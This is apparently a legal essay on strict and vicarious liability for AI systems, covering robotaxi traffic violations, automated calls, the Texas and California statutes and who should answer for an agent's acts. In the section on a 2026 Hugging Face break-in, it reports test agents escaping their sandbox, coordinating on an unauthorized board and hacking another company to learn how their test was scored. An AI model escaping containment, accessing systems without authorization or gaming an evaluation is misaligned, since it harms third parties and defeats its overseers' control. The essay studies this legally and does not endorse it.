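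The penalty and stigma are harder to call small. The misdemeanor carries up to a year in prison, and its indirect consequences can be worse than the sentence. Three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty in 2007, as responsible officers, to misdemeanor misbranding of the painkiller OxyContin. The federal health department then barred them from federal health programs for 12 years. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court agreed that the department could exclude them but told it to justify the length. The offense therefore fits the category better when the defendant is a company facing a fine than an officer whose career is at stake.

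Civil law mostly governs automated calls, so the test applies only by analogy. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calling a cell phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the recipient's consent, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Anyone who receives such a call can sue for $500 without proving loss or fault, and the court may triple the sum if the caller acted willfully or knowingly. The money goes to the recipient, but it works much like a fine because the sum is fixed regardless of loss.

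The third factor used to be a problem for this rule. Phone companies reassign old numbers, so a caller with valid consent on file could reach a stranger who had never agreed. In 2021 the Commission opened a database of reassigned numbers, and callers who check it have protection from liability if the answer is wrong. An agent can check the database before every call. The Commission kept a strict rule and gave callers a practical way to obey it, which Lord Evershed thought was missing in Lim's case.

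### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents meant to work in isolation escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

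Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). A lawsuit filed in September nevertheless claims that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

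The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, "Crimes and Criminal Procedure." Intentionally entering a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it carries up to one year in prison for a first offense, or up to five if the offender did it for commercial gain or to further another crime. Some forms of damage carry maximum sentences of ten years or more. A conviction would also badly hurt a technology company's reputation. The fourth and fifth factors therefore fail.

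Congress made computer hacking a crime by statute in the 1980s, but the offense is closer in substance to trespass and theft. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court required proof of intent for theft even where the statute left it out. The second factor, difficulty of proving intent, doesn't apply to ordinary hackers, because their methods usually show what they meant to do. It applies mainly when software acts without instructions. The third factor, the defendant's ability to prevent the violation, probably holds. Containing a capable agent is difficult, but a company can choose not to test one on a machine with any route to the internet.

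### Offenses defined by a state of mind

Kingston, following the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, sorts offenses by the mental state they require. Some require knowledge, others require only negligence, and strict liability offenses require neither. Running a red light, the misbranding misdemeanor and the basic claim over an automated call all fall under strict liability, though tripling the damages for a call requires willfulness or knowledge. Hacking and fraud require knowledge. Kingston infers that when somebody built a program for an innocent purpose, prosecutors may be unable to use offenses that require knowledge but can still use the other two kinds.

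A legislature could move hacking or fraud into the strict group by removing the mental-state requirement, but it would then have a different offense. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) gives two examples. In one, a struggling hospital's AI billing agent starts assigning codes that inflate what the government pays. Health care fraud means carrying out a scheme to defraud "knowingly and willfully". Without those words, the offense would cover inaccurate bills, which hospitals send by mistake all the time. In the other example, an AI trading agent engages in spoofing, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. Traders lawfully cancel orders every day, and a canceled order is spoofing only if the trader already intended to cancel it when placing it.

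Computer intrusion is similar, if less extreme. People constantly connect to other people's computers, and sometimes they reach a page or file that the owner meant to keep private. The hacking statute distinguishes them from criminals by their intent. Congress relaxed this requirement in one provision, under which a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorization and causes damage and loss is guilty even if the damage was an accident. This is the mixed form that Sistare described, with strict liability for the damage but not for the entry. The statute also bars civil suits under it for negligent software design, another sign that Congress did not mean it to cover mere carelessness.

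Several lawyers have tried to apply the existing law to OpenAI anyway. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside could be reckless, and that one part of the statute covers recklessly causing damage. But that part also requires intentional access, as the blogger seldo points out in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, concluding that there is "no such thing as negligently hacking someone." *AI Gone Rogue* also cites the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and government computers in 1988. The appeals court held only that the government did not have to prove he meant to cause the damage. Morris had meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a test.

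Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, argues that the first company whose agents escaped could say it didn't know they could, but that after several incidents the next one is at least "knowing". This is the best argument for using the current law, but it probably proves recklessness more readily than knowledge. The Justice Department's policy on charging this crime, *9-48.000*, requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that, at the time of the access, the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorized. A company that has read about three escapes knows a fourth is possible, but that doesn't mean it knows when its agents are inside a particular stranger's servers. If it runs so many tests that an escape somewhere is practically certain, a jury might call that knowledge, but the access still wouldn't be intentional.

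Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not rely on this statute as it now stands. Judges may also be reluctant to apply it. In a 2026 dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, a federal appeals court urged caution about extending the statute to new technologies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). President Trump ordered prosecutors in June 2026 to prioritize cases of hacking with AI, but an executive order can't reduce what they must prove to establish a crime.

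Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right, but the replacement adds a person with a state of mind, which the case lacks. Peterson and Nolette note that a company's criminal intent has to come from particular employees, and they expect an AI agent's own "intent" to be mostly unreadable. At Hugging Face it was fairly readable. METR's investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. Such reasoning from an employee would be strong evidence of knowledge, but current law has no settled way to attribute an AI agent's knowledge to OpenAI.

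Software has made knowledge hard to prove before. Kingston describes a British teenager accused of an attack that overloaded another computer. His lawyer argued that a malicious program had launched the attack from his machine and then erased itself, and the jury could not rule that out. Prosecutors can also fail when they have human decisions and company records to point to. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fire, on the theory that executives knew the fuel tank was dangerous. The jury acquitted the company. The article also concludes that the unpredictability of AI systems arguably shields their makers from liability for crimes that require knowledge or willfulness.

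A legislature that wants to reach cases like Hugging Face would therefore do better to write a separate offense, such as operating an AI system that enters a computer without authorization, with its own penalty. Keeping the hacking statute's prison terms could raise a constitutional problem. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Wulff* (1985) concerned a man who sold an undercover agent a necklace of hawk and owl talons, a felony that required no proof of knowledge and carried up to two years in prison. The court struck the felony down, holding that due process allows Congress to drop intent only if the penalty is relatively small and the conviction does little damage to reputation. The Environmental Law Reporter (1984) summarizes an earlier trial court ruling that the same bird law's misdemeanor provisions satisfied all the *Holdridge* factors but the felony violated due process.

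The Third Circuit (1986) disagreed with *Wulff* and upheld the same felony provision, and Congress ended the disagreement that year by adding the word "knowingly". A strict liability offense with a modest fine would be allowed under either decision, but a modest fine seems too small for an attack of some 17,000 separate actions. A civil penalty that rises with the harm would work better, since neither case limits penalties imposed without a conviction.

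### One software fault, 1,000 violations

Suppose a software update makes a fleet of self-driving cars misread one type of arrow signal, and they run 1,000 red lights before anyone notices. At $200 each, the fines come to $200,000, but the deployer will say it made one mistake.

Courts settle such questions by asking what the legislature meant to count as one violation. In *United States v. Universal C.I.T. Credit Corp.* (1952), prosecutors filed 32 counts against an employer for breaking wage, overtime and record-keeping rules. The Supreme Court held that the statute punished a course of conduct, so violations that came from a single management decision were one offense. *Bittner v. United States* (2023) concerned a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for failing to report foreign bank accounts, even if the failure wasn't willful. The government counted 272 accounts over five years and assessed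 $2.72 million. The Court voted 5–4 to count the five annual reports instead, which reduced the maximum to $50,000.

Under ordinary traffic law, the faulty update produces 1,000 offenses and a $200,000 bill. If a red-light rule applies regardless of state of mind, there are only crossings to count, and each crossing put different people at risk. The fleet's lawyers would want the court to follow the wage case, because a faulty update looks a lot like a single decision. But counting decisions made sense there because the wage statute punished only willful violations. If 1,000 taxi drivers each ran one light, they would owe $200,000 between them, and it would be odd to charge a driverless fleet $200 for the same thing.

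Whether $200,000 in fines is a small penalty depends on who pays. If 1,000 cars ran one light each, the fine is $200 per car, the same as a human driver would pay. A restaurant chain whose three rented robots repeated the same illegal crossing for a year might owe as much, which could ruin it. Penalties can grow much larger for automated calls, and an AI agent can place millions of them without a call center. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls, and at $500 each the award was $925,220,000. The appeals court upheld the liability but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether so large a total violated due process.

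The small-penalty factor is meant to limit what a blameless defendant can lose, so it should apply to the total penalty that one fault can produce. A legislature could cap the total for violations before reasonable monitoring would have revealed the fault, and charge the full amount for every violation after that. The state would still not have to prove that the deployer was at fault to win. The deployer's care would affect only the size of the penalty, much as a caller's knowledge does in the law on automated calls.

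### Violations that seem right

Suppose a driverless car stops behind a delivery van that is double-parked on a two-lane street with a solid center line. A careful human driver would wait for a gap and cross the line. Or suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car at a red light and can only get through if the car edges into the junction. If the law fines both maneuvers, the third factor looks weak, because the law cannot properly expect people to meet a standard that sensible drivers regularly break.

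Strict liability can allow a necessity defense, which excuses someone who breaks a rule to prevent a greater harm. In *State v. Brown* (1982), a Wisconsin driver said he had sped up to get away from a car bearing down on him, which turned out to be a police car. The state's supreme court accepted that speeding is a strict liability offense but held that he could still argue justification, since his reason for speeding was separate from whether he had meant to speed.

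The necessity defense is awkward to apply to AI systems. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft that many states have borrowed from, justifies conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary" to avoid a greater harm, so a court would again have to look for a state of mind. The engineer who wrote the driving policy had beliefs about double-parked vans in general but none about this one, and the law does not treat the car as having beliefs. A court could instead ask whether the maneuver was in fact necessary, which is probably the better question for a machine. But it would have to ask this very often, because a large fleet meets blocked lanes many times a day, far more often than a human driver does. The fleet's deployer also has to decide beforehand what the cars will do, and the necessity defense is a poor fit for that kind of company policy.

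Legislatures can instead write the exception into the rule, and for blocked lanes many already have. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, lets drivers go left of center when an obstruction makes it necessary, even in no-passing zones, if they yield to oncoming traffic. Britain's Highway Code has a more exact exception, which an engineer can program. Drivers may cross a solid white line, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to pass a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 miles per hour or less. Hörnle, in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, likewise prefers specific rules for making, programming and using robots, because general prohibitions give too little guidance.

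To write exceptions, lawmakers must also decide cases that they have so far left to police discretion. British law does not let an ordinary driver cross a red light to make way for an ambulance, although officers and courts can be lenient. A driverless car will follow whichever rule its developer programs every time, so being lenient in individual cases amounts to changing the rule. In 2018 the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever mount the sidewalk to let an emergency vehicle pass. It is better for lawmakers to settle such questions publicly for all companies than to leave each one to guess.

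Written exceptions should cover the situations a fleet meets regularly, and the necessity defense should remain available for those nobody foresaw, such as a car running a red light to escape a truck whose brakes have failed. Under the Model Penal Code, the general defense is already unavailable where the law deals specifically with the situation. A deployer could then not claim necessity for crossing a line in circumstances the legislature had considered and refused to exempt.

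### The Texas act and proof of intent

Texas's main AI statute, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, requires intent. The act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Other provisions cover systems deployed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or with the "sole intent" of infringing constitutional rights. Worse results for a protected group do not by themselves prove intent to discriminate.

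Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A company also has a defense if it discovered the violation through its own testing. None of the four violations above would breach these prohibitions on the facts assumed here. Even the break-in at Hugging Face would not, because OpenAI did not aim to encourage a crime.

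By the five factors, Texas has a good case for requiring intent. The penalties are large, and a finding that a company set out to discriminate or to encourage suicide would do it lasting damage. As with fraud, intent is part of what makes the conduct wrong. But the act doesn't cover a hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their race if nobody intended it to, though federal employment law may. An earlier bill would have required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, but the legislature dropped that duty. The phrase "sole intent" narrows the act further, since a company that also hoped to make money could claim another purpose.

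The Texas act's intent requirement is a poor guide for rules like the one against running red lights, where the penalty is small and the danger is the same whatever anyone intended. Texas itself fines drivers for running red lights without requiring proof of intent.

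## Who answers for what the system did

Strict liability removes the mental element of an offense, but the defendant must still have done something. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) quotes a criminal law treatise that calls a voluntary act "an absolute requirement for criminal liability." Under the Model Penal Code, reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep are not voluntary acts, and a failure to act counts only if the person had a legal duty to act and was physically able to. A driver who rolls through a red light during her first seizure has therefore not committed the offense, even though it requires no intent.

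Under strict liability, a court does not ask about intent, but it still has to decide who committed the act. This is rarely an issue when a human runs a red light, because the driver was controlling the car. When software drives, nobody from the company is at the junction, and the software is not a person. A legislature can make deployment itself the prohibited act, attribute the system's conduct to the deployer, or attach liability to a status such as ownership. These approaches can lead to different defendants, and they leave different defenses open.

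### Deployment as the act

In *State v. Baker* (1977), a Kansas driver caught doing 77 miles per hour in a 55 zone said his cruise control had stuck and sped up the car. The Kansas Court of Appeals upheld his conviction because speeding required no intent and he had voluntarily switched on the device, giving it partial control of the car. The court distinguished cases from other states in which brakes or a throttle had failed without warning, because those parts are essential to driving and cruise control is optional.

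A deployer that sends out a driverless car has made a similar choice and handed over much more control. One advantage of treating that choice as the act is that it really happened and the organization that made it is easy to find. But Baker was in the car when it sped up, whereas a company may launch its fleet months before one of its cars runs a light. The launch must also have caused the violation, which is doubtful if, say, a hacker takes over the car.

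Basing liability on deployment also makes violations harder to count, since a company that launches its fleet once can argue that it committed one offense, however many red lights the cars run. A statute that takes this approach should treat each red light a car runs as a separate violation.

A legislature could instead give deployers a duty to keep their systems from crossing on red, so that every crossing counts as the deployer's failure to act. This is close to the theory behind *Park*, in which the officer was liable for not using his power to prevent the violation. However, the Model Penal Code punishes an omission only if the person could physically have done what the law required.

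### Treating software as an employee

An employer's vicarious liability is called respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to corporate crime, upholding the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates on sugar shipments. A corporation can now be guilty of an employee's crime if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the corporation.

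The doctrine presupposes an employee, so a company that replaces its staff with software may reduce its liability. The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has tried to close this loophole in several articles. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) asks what it could mean for an algorithm to act when the law recognizes only the acts of people. He summarized his answer on Oxford Law Blogs (2020). An employee's conduct counts as the corporation's because the corporation controls the employee's work and benefits from it. The same can be true of its software, so he would treat an injury caused by an algorithm as the corporation's own action when the corporation controls the algorithm and seeks to benefit from it.

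Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that the law treat a corporation as "employing" an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm caused civil or criminal harm, the corporation would be liable as if a human employee had done so, and prosecutors could use the rules they already have for employees.

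A robotaxi company easily meets this test, since it decides where its cars drive, can recall them at any time and keeps the fares. The proposal is also easier to apply to a red-light rule than to fraud. A fraud conviction would require a court to attribute to the company both the software's conduct and something like its knowledge, whereas a red-light violation requires only the conduct, which a camera can show.

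However, under respondeat superior, an employer usually doesn't answer for a "frolic", such as a courier's detour to visit a friend. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. If they had been human, OpenAI could have argued that they were no longer doing their jobs, and the law could have held them liable instead. When an AI agent strays from its task, the same argument would leave nobody liable. A statute that extends respondeat superior to AI should therefore drop the requirement that the conduct be within the scope of the job.

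Diamantis (2023) became more demanding in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, which sets out criteria for any such model, including good outcomes, a realistic chance of adoption and encouragement for explainable software. He concludes that most available models fail these criteria, though he expects their failures to help in finding a better one. Some of the difficulty comes from his concern with justice for victims, so a fixed fine for running a red light is a simpler problem.

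### Whether the AI itself should have duties

Abbott and Sarch open with Random Darknet Shopper, an artwork in the form of a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online market. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport and had them sent to a Swiss gallery. The police seized the program and its purchases but later returned everything except the drug. The artists had at least chosen the market. Abbott and Sarch then imagine a program that buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from student discussions to order radioactive material and causes deaths, although its programmers and the university took reasonable care.

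Abbott and Sarch call cases like this, in which no identifiable person is criminally culpable, "Hard AI Crime". Existing doctrine doesn't cover them. An adult who uses a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty because the child is an "innocent agent", but that rule requires the adult to intend or at least know what the child will do. Abbott and Sarch find the idea of convicting the AI itself coherent, but they reject it because it would require major legal changes, might encourage people to see AI as having the standing of a person, and could lead to AI systems gradually acquiring rights.

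They would instead designate a human or corporate "Responsible Person" for each system. They considered a public register but thought it impractical, since every system would need an entry because even an innocuous program might commit an unforeseeable crime. They prefer a default order of responsibility. The manufacturer or supplier would be responsible for a commercial product. For any other system, the owner would be responsible, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify the developer.

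Under their preferred version, the Responsible Person must supervise the system and commits a crime only by neglecting that duty. They also describe a bolder version with strict criminal liability, preferably punished only by fines, but have "serious reservations" about it. They would accept strict criminal liability only as a last resort, as for unusually dangerous activities. They doubt that using AI is one, and expect that in some fields it will be unreasonable not to use it. These are good reasons not to convict a software company of homicide without fault. They are much weaker reasons not to fine it for running a red light, because the authors accept that strict liability is generally confined to minor infractions and regulatory offenses, and a traffic violation is one of these. They also find strict civil liability less troubling.

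In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose placing legal duties on the AI itself. The law would treat capable AI agents as "legal actors", which can take actions of their own and owe duties but need not have rights. They argue that an agent able to reason about the law can adjust its behavior to it. They write that although we blame the stabber and not the knife, the law could reasonably require a knife to pull in its blade if it could sense that someone was about to commit murder with it. In a critical reply, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for existing legal actors that lack full personhood and finds a candidate in Spanish law.

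Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, and ordinary law does not treat software as one. Under legal actorship, the robot itself would have broken the traffic code, and its deployer could be held liable for the violation. But a city can get the same result with a rule that treats a robot's crossing as its deployer's. Legal actorship is more useful for offenses that require intent, because O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest ways to infer an AI agent's mental state from its instructions and written reasoning.

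Their main aim is to make people build and use agents that are designed to obey the law. One of the basic options they list for legislators is to make anyone who deploys an agent strictly liable if it is not "law following". They don't endorse this option over the others, which include a duty of reasonable care for developers and liability for people who knowingly use a lawless agent. The strict rule differs from a fine for each violation because a regulator would have to show that the agent was not generally disposed to obey the law, and a single violation, such as running a red light, is poor evidence of that. They expect even law-following agents to break the law occasionally, and they treat liability for those lapses as a separate question.

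They also have less faith than Abbott and Sarch in penalties after the event, because violations may be hard to detect, some companies will have too little money to pay, and immunity rules often protect governments. They therefore favor testing agents before deployment where the stakes are high, particularly in government. Difficulty of detection is less of a problem for a robotaxi than for an agent working inside a company's computers, since traffic violations are among the easier ones to detect.

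### Liability that comes with ownership

A camera that photographs a license plate proves that a car ran a red light, but often not who was driving. Many cities therefore fine the registered owner. Chicago fined owners $90, and some of them sued, arguing that the city could not constitutionally make them pay for other people's driving. In *Idris v. City of Chicago* (2009), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled for the city. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that owners could otherwise blame a friend or a child, and the city would find it almost impossible to prove them wrong. Owners who had to pay would be more careful about lending their cars, and could often recover the money from the driver.

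The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004). The Dutch authorities had fined a man because the driver of his car failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. Dutch law allowed them to fine the registered owner when they could not immediately identify the driver. He complained that this violated the presumption of innocence, but the court declared the complaint inadmissible. It accepted that the rule served road safety by preventing such offenses from going unpunished, and noted that he could contest the fine in court. An owner could avoid paying by showing, for example, that someone had used the car against his will and that he could not reasonably have prevented it.

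Both rulings support fining someone who was not driving, but the fines were small, and in both cases the owner could blame a human driver and perhaps ask that driver for the money. A driverless car has no such driver, and its maker is easy to identify. The remaining argument for fining owners is that they choose who drives. This argument suits a fleet company that selects, tests and updates its own software. It is less convincing for a private owner, who can decide whether to use the software but can't change how it drives. Some legislatures avoid relying on ownership by specifying in the statute who counts as the driver of a driverless car.

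Liability for animals provides an older model. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that people sue an animal's owner or keeper because an animal cannot be a defendant. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, would adapt Britain's Animals Act 1971 by treating the user of an AI agent as its "keeper" and asking whether the user knew it was dangerous. He concedes that this would probably reintroduce foreseeability. Under the act, the keeper of a tiger pays for the damage it does regardless of what the keeper knew, while the keeper of a dog generally pays only if he knew of the trait that made it dangerous. Krook's version is close to the rule for dogs, so a legislature that wanted strict liability would have to adopt the rule for tigers.

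### Developer, deployer or user

If a robotaxi company builds its own software and runs its own cars, it hardly matters whether the law holds the developer, the deployer or the owner liable, because the company is all three. The only other person who could be held liable is the passenger, who chose the destination but had no say in how the car got there.

Suppose instead that a small clinic buys an AI agent from a software company to handle its paperwork, and the agent sends a patient's records to the wrong insurer. State law fines anyone who discloses records without consent. The clinic decided which files the agent could open and whether a receptionist would check its messages. The software company trained the agent, can change it overnight, and may have heard of the same mistake from 50 other clinics.

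Krook would divide liability according to the type of risk. He begins with a user who tells an agent "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to do the physical work. He concludes that the user acted by giving the instruction but had no criminal intent. He assesses the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the people the agent hires in five such scenarios, which gives 20 results. Only one is clear liability, for a user who set out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party escapes liability.

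To close these gaps, he proposes strict liability for users, and for the people an agent hires, when the risk is common knowledge. The clinic would then have to pay if it is common knowledge that such agents misdirect mail. Developers would be strictly liable for systemic risks, which he defines as large-scale harms to whole societies, economies or infrastructures. But many faults fit neither category. A flaw that affects 50 clinics and that only the developer has noticed is neither common knowledge nor a systemic risk. His test also requires a court to decide what people commonly know about a fast-changing technology, which is an odd requirement when strict liability is meant to remove the need for proof of fault.

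The proposals agree about the robotaxi company but not about the clinic:

| Basis of liability | Robotaxi company that builds and runs its cars | Clinic that buys an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment as the act | Company | Clinic |
| Substantial control and benefit (Diamantis) | Company | Clinic, if its control is substantial; perhaps also the developer |
| Default Responsible Person (Abbott and Sarch) | Company | Developer or seller |
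| Strict liability for deploying a lawless agent (an option in O'Keefe and colleagues) | Company, if the system is lawless | Developer or seller, if the agent is lawless |
| Type of risk (Krook) | Company for systemic risks; unclear for an ordinary red light | Clinic for commonly known risks, developer for systemic ones |
| Ownership | Company | Perhaps nobody in practice |

Two of the entries for the clinic need explaining. O'Keefe and colleagues define deploying as, roughly, "making available for use by others", so their deployer is the software company, and the clinic is a user. In the more common sense, the clinic deploys the agent by using it. A statute that left the word undefined would invite years of litigation. Ownership also works badly for software, because customers usually license it and it often runs on the developer's servers, so the clinic may own only the laptop on the reception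 desk.

Mukherjee and Chang would have courts decide such cases one at a time, drawing a graph of how each company's choices contributed to what the system did and using it to apportion blame. That could be worthwhile after a fatal crash or a price-fixing scheme, but for a fine of a few hundred dollars, the analysis would cost far more than the penalty.

For routine violations, the better rule is to hold the deployer (whoever put the system to work) liable and let it recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault. A regulator can easily find the clinic, and the clinic can limit what the agent does. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, a study of German law, places control "at the heart of liability". By that standard, the clinic can fairly be held liable for anything it could have restricted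 or checked, but the law should fine the developer directly for behavior the clinic could neither see nor change. Small customers rarely negotiate their software contracts, so a right of recovery may be worth little to them. Abbott and Sarch recognize this problem and would forbid suppliers of commercial products from shifting their liability to consumers, and a clinic would need similar protection.

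### The Uber crash in Tempe

When nobody has settled in advance who answers for a system, blame can fall on the person closest to it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but it also criticized Uber's assessment of safety risks and its oversight of its drivers.

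The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never correctly predicted her path, partly because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had stopped putting a second employee in each test car. In 2019 a county prosecutor nevertheless found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The next year a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

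The driver was at fault, so this was not a Hard AI Crime. It was easier to prove one employee's carelessness from a phone record than a company's from years of engineering decisions. Strict liability could have made Uber liable without proof of carelessness, but only under a rule that named the company. A strict rule that applied to "the operator" might have made the driver even easier to convict. When a car has a person on board, whom the rule holds liable can therefore matter more than whether it requires fault.

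Abbott and Sarch foresaw a similar danger in their own proposal. If a company owns the system and an individual has to be its Responsible Person, they want that individual to be an executive, so the company can't set up a junior employee as a "fall guy". Krook observes that when nobody can trace an agent's user, the police will have a strong incentive to go after the people the agent hired, because they are the only people the police can find. His proposal to make those workers strictly liable for commonly known risks would add to that incentive. Someone who accepts $20 to deliver a package for an agent usually has less control over the scheme than anyone else involved.

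### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in October 2025 and in effect since January 1, 2026, addresses one part of the problem in civil suits. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the clinic's agent sent a patient's records to her employer and she lost her job, neither the clinic nor the software company could argue that the agent acted on its own.

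The law does not make either the clinic or the software company strictly liable. The patient would have to prove the elements of her claim, which in a negligence case include a lack of reasonable care. Defendants also keep their other defenses, and may offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of others. For example, the clinic could argue that nobody could have expected the mistake, or that the software company was mostly to blame. The law covers developers, modifiers and users alike and does not rank them.

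AB 316 also applies only when a plaintiff claims to have been harmed, so it would not help a city fine the deployer of a robot that crossed an empty street on red. A penalty statute could borrow AB 316's rule against blaming the machine, but the statute would also have to state that the crossing counts as the deployer's own act, because defeating a defense does not prove that the defendant did anything.

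## How driverless vehicle laws assign traffic violations

Driverless cars are the one kind of AI system for which many legislatures have already decided who is responsible when the system breaks a rule, though their decisions differ. Texas and Arizona let police ticket a company. Florida makes the software the legal operator but does not specify who pays the fine. France and Germany still base liability on fault, and Britain leaves violations to a regulator. California nearly allowed police to ticket companies in 2024, but in the last days of the session legislators replaced the tickets with a notice that carries no fine.

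### California's AB 1777

When Assemblymember Phil Ting introduced Assembly Bill 1777 in January 2024, San Francisco's police did not know whether they could cite a driverless car for a moving violation, or whom to cite. Ting wanted the law to treat these cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel", according to *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Transportation.

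Under the May 16 draft of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), if a car broke a traffic law with nobody in the driver's seat, or while driving itself with someone in the seat, the citation "shall be issued to the manufacturer." If the self-driving technology was off, the driver got the ticket as usual. The manufacturer could contest a citation under the ordinary procedures. If a technical or software error had caused the violation, the manufacturer also had to fix the error within 60 days of the conviction or judgment.

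California's Vehicle Code defines "manufacturer" to include any company that converts a finished car by installing autonomous technology, so Waymo, rather than Jaguar, is the manufacturer of Waymo's converted Jaguars. The draft therefore put liability on the developer. This makes no difference for Waymo, which also operates its cars, but a taxi firm that bought driverless cars from another company would not have received the tickets.

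The draft did not mention intent or care, but naming the manufacturer was enough to create strict liability because the underlying traffic rules were already strict. A human driver who runs a red light in California cannot escape the ticket by proving that she is usually careful, and under the draft a manufacturer could not have escaped it by proving that it had tested the software well.

The duty to fix the error was more unusual, because human drivers aren't ordered to correct whatever made them miss a light. But a software error probably affects every car in the fleet. The committee's staff noticed that the bill set no consequence for a company that missed the 60-day deadline. They also could not see how license points would apply to a car. Finally, staff thought that any citable offense would in theory prove a breach of the company's permit, since companies certify that their cars can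 follow the rules of the road.

On August 23, 2024, eight days before the legislative deadline, Ting removed the citation from the bill. The enacted law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, allows a police officer who observes an alleged violation by a self-driving car to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The notice lists the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the license plate. The manufacturer must send it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, unless the department sets a different deadline. The notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer may dispute what happened. The repair deadline in the May draft started from a conviction, and a notice cannot lead to one.

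### Why the citation became a notice

The courts made the clearest request for the change. On August 2, 2024, the Judicial Council, which runs California's state courts, told the Senate Appropriations Committee that it opposed the bill. Its director of governmental affairs, Jasperson (2024), explained in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* that traffic courts and their penalties are for individuals. A company might never receive the citation, and the court would then add penalties for failing to appear and failing to pay. Courts collect unpaid fines by suspending licenses, garnishing wages and intercepting tax refunds, and it was unclear how these methods would work against a manufacturer. The council also thought that traffic court was a slow way to tell a company its car was malfunctioning, so the car would stay dangerous for longer.

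The first two objections are fairly weak for a robotaxi fleet. The council accepted that the DMV probably has accurate contact details for fully autonomous vehicle companies, and was more worried about ordinary cars with some autonomous features. A company that ignores its fines could also lose its permit, much as a driver could lose a license. The third objection is stronger, because a court that hears a minor case weeks later is a poor channel for reporting software errors.

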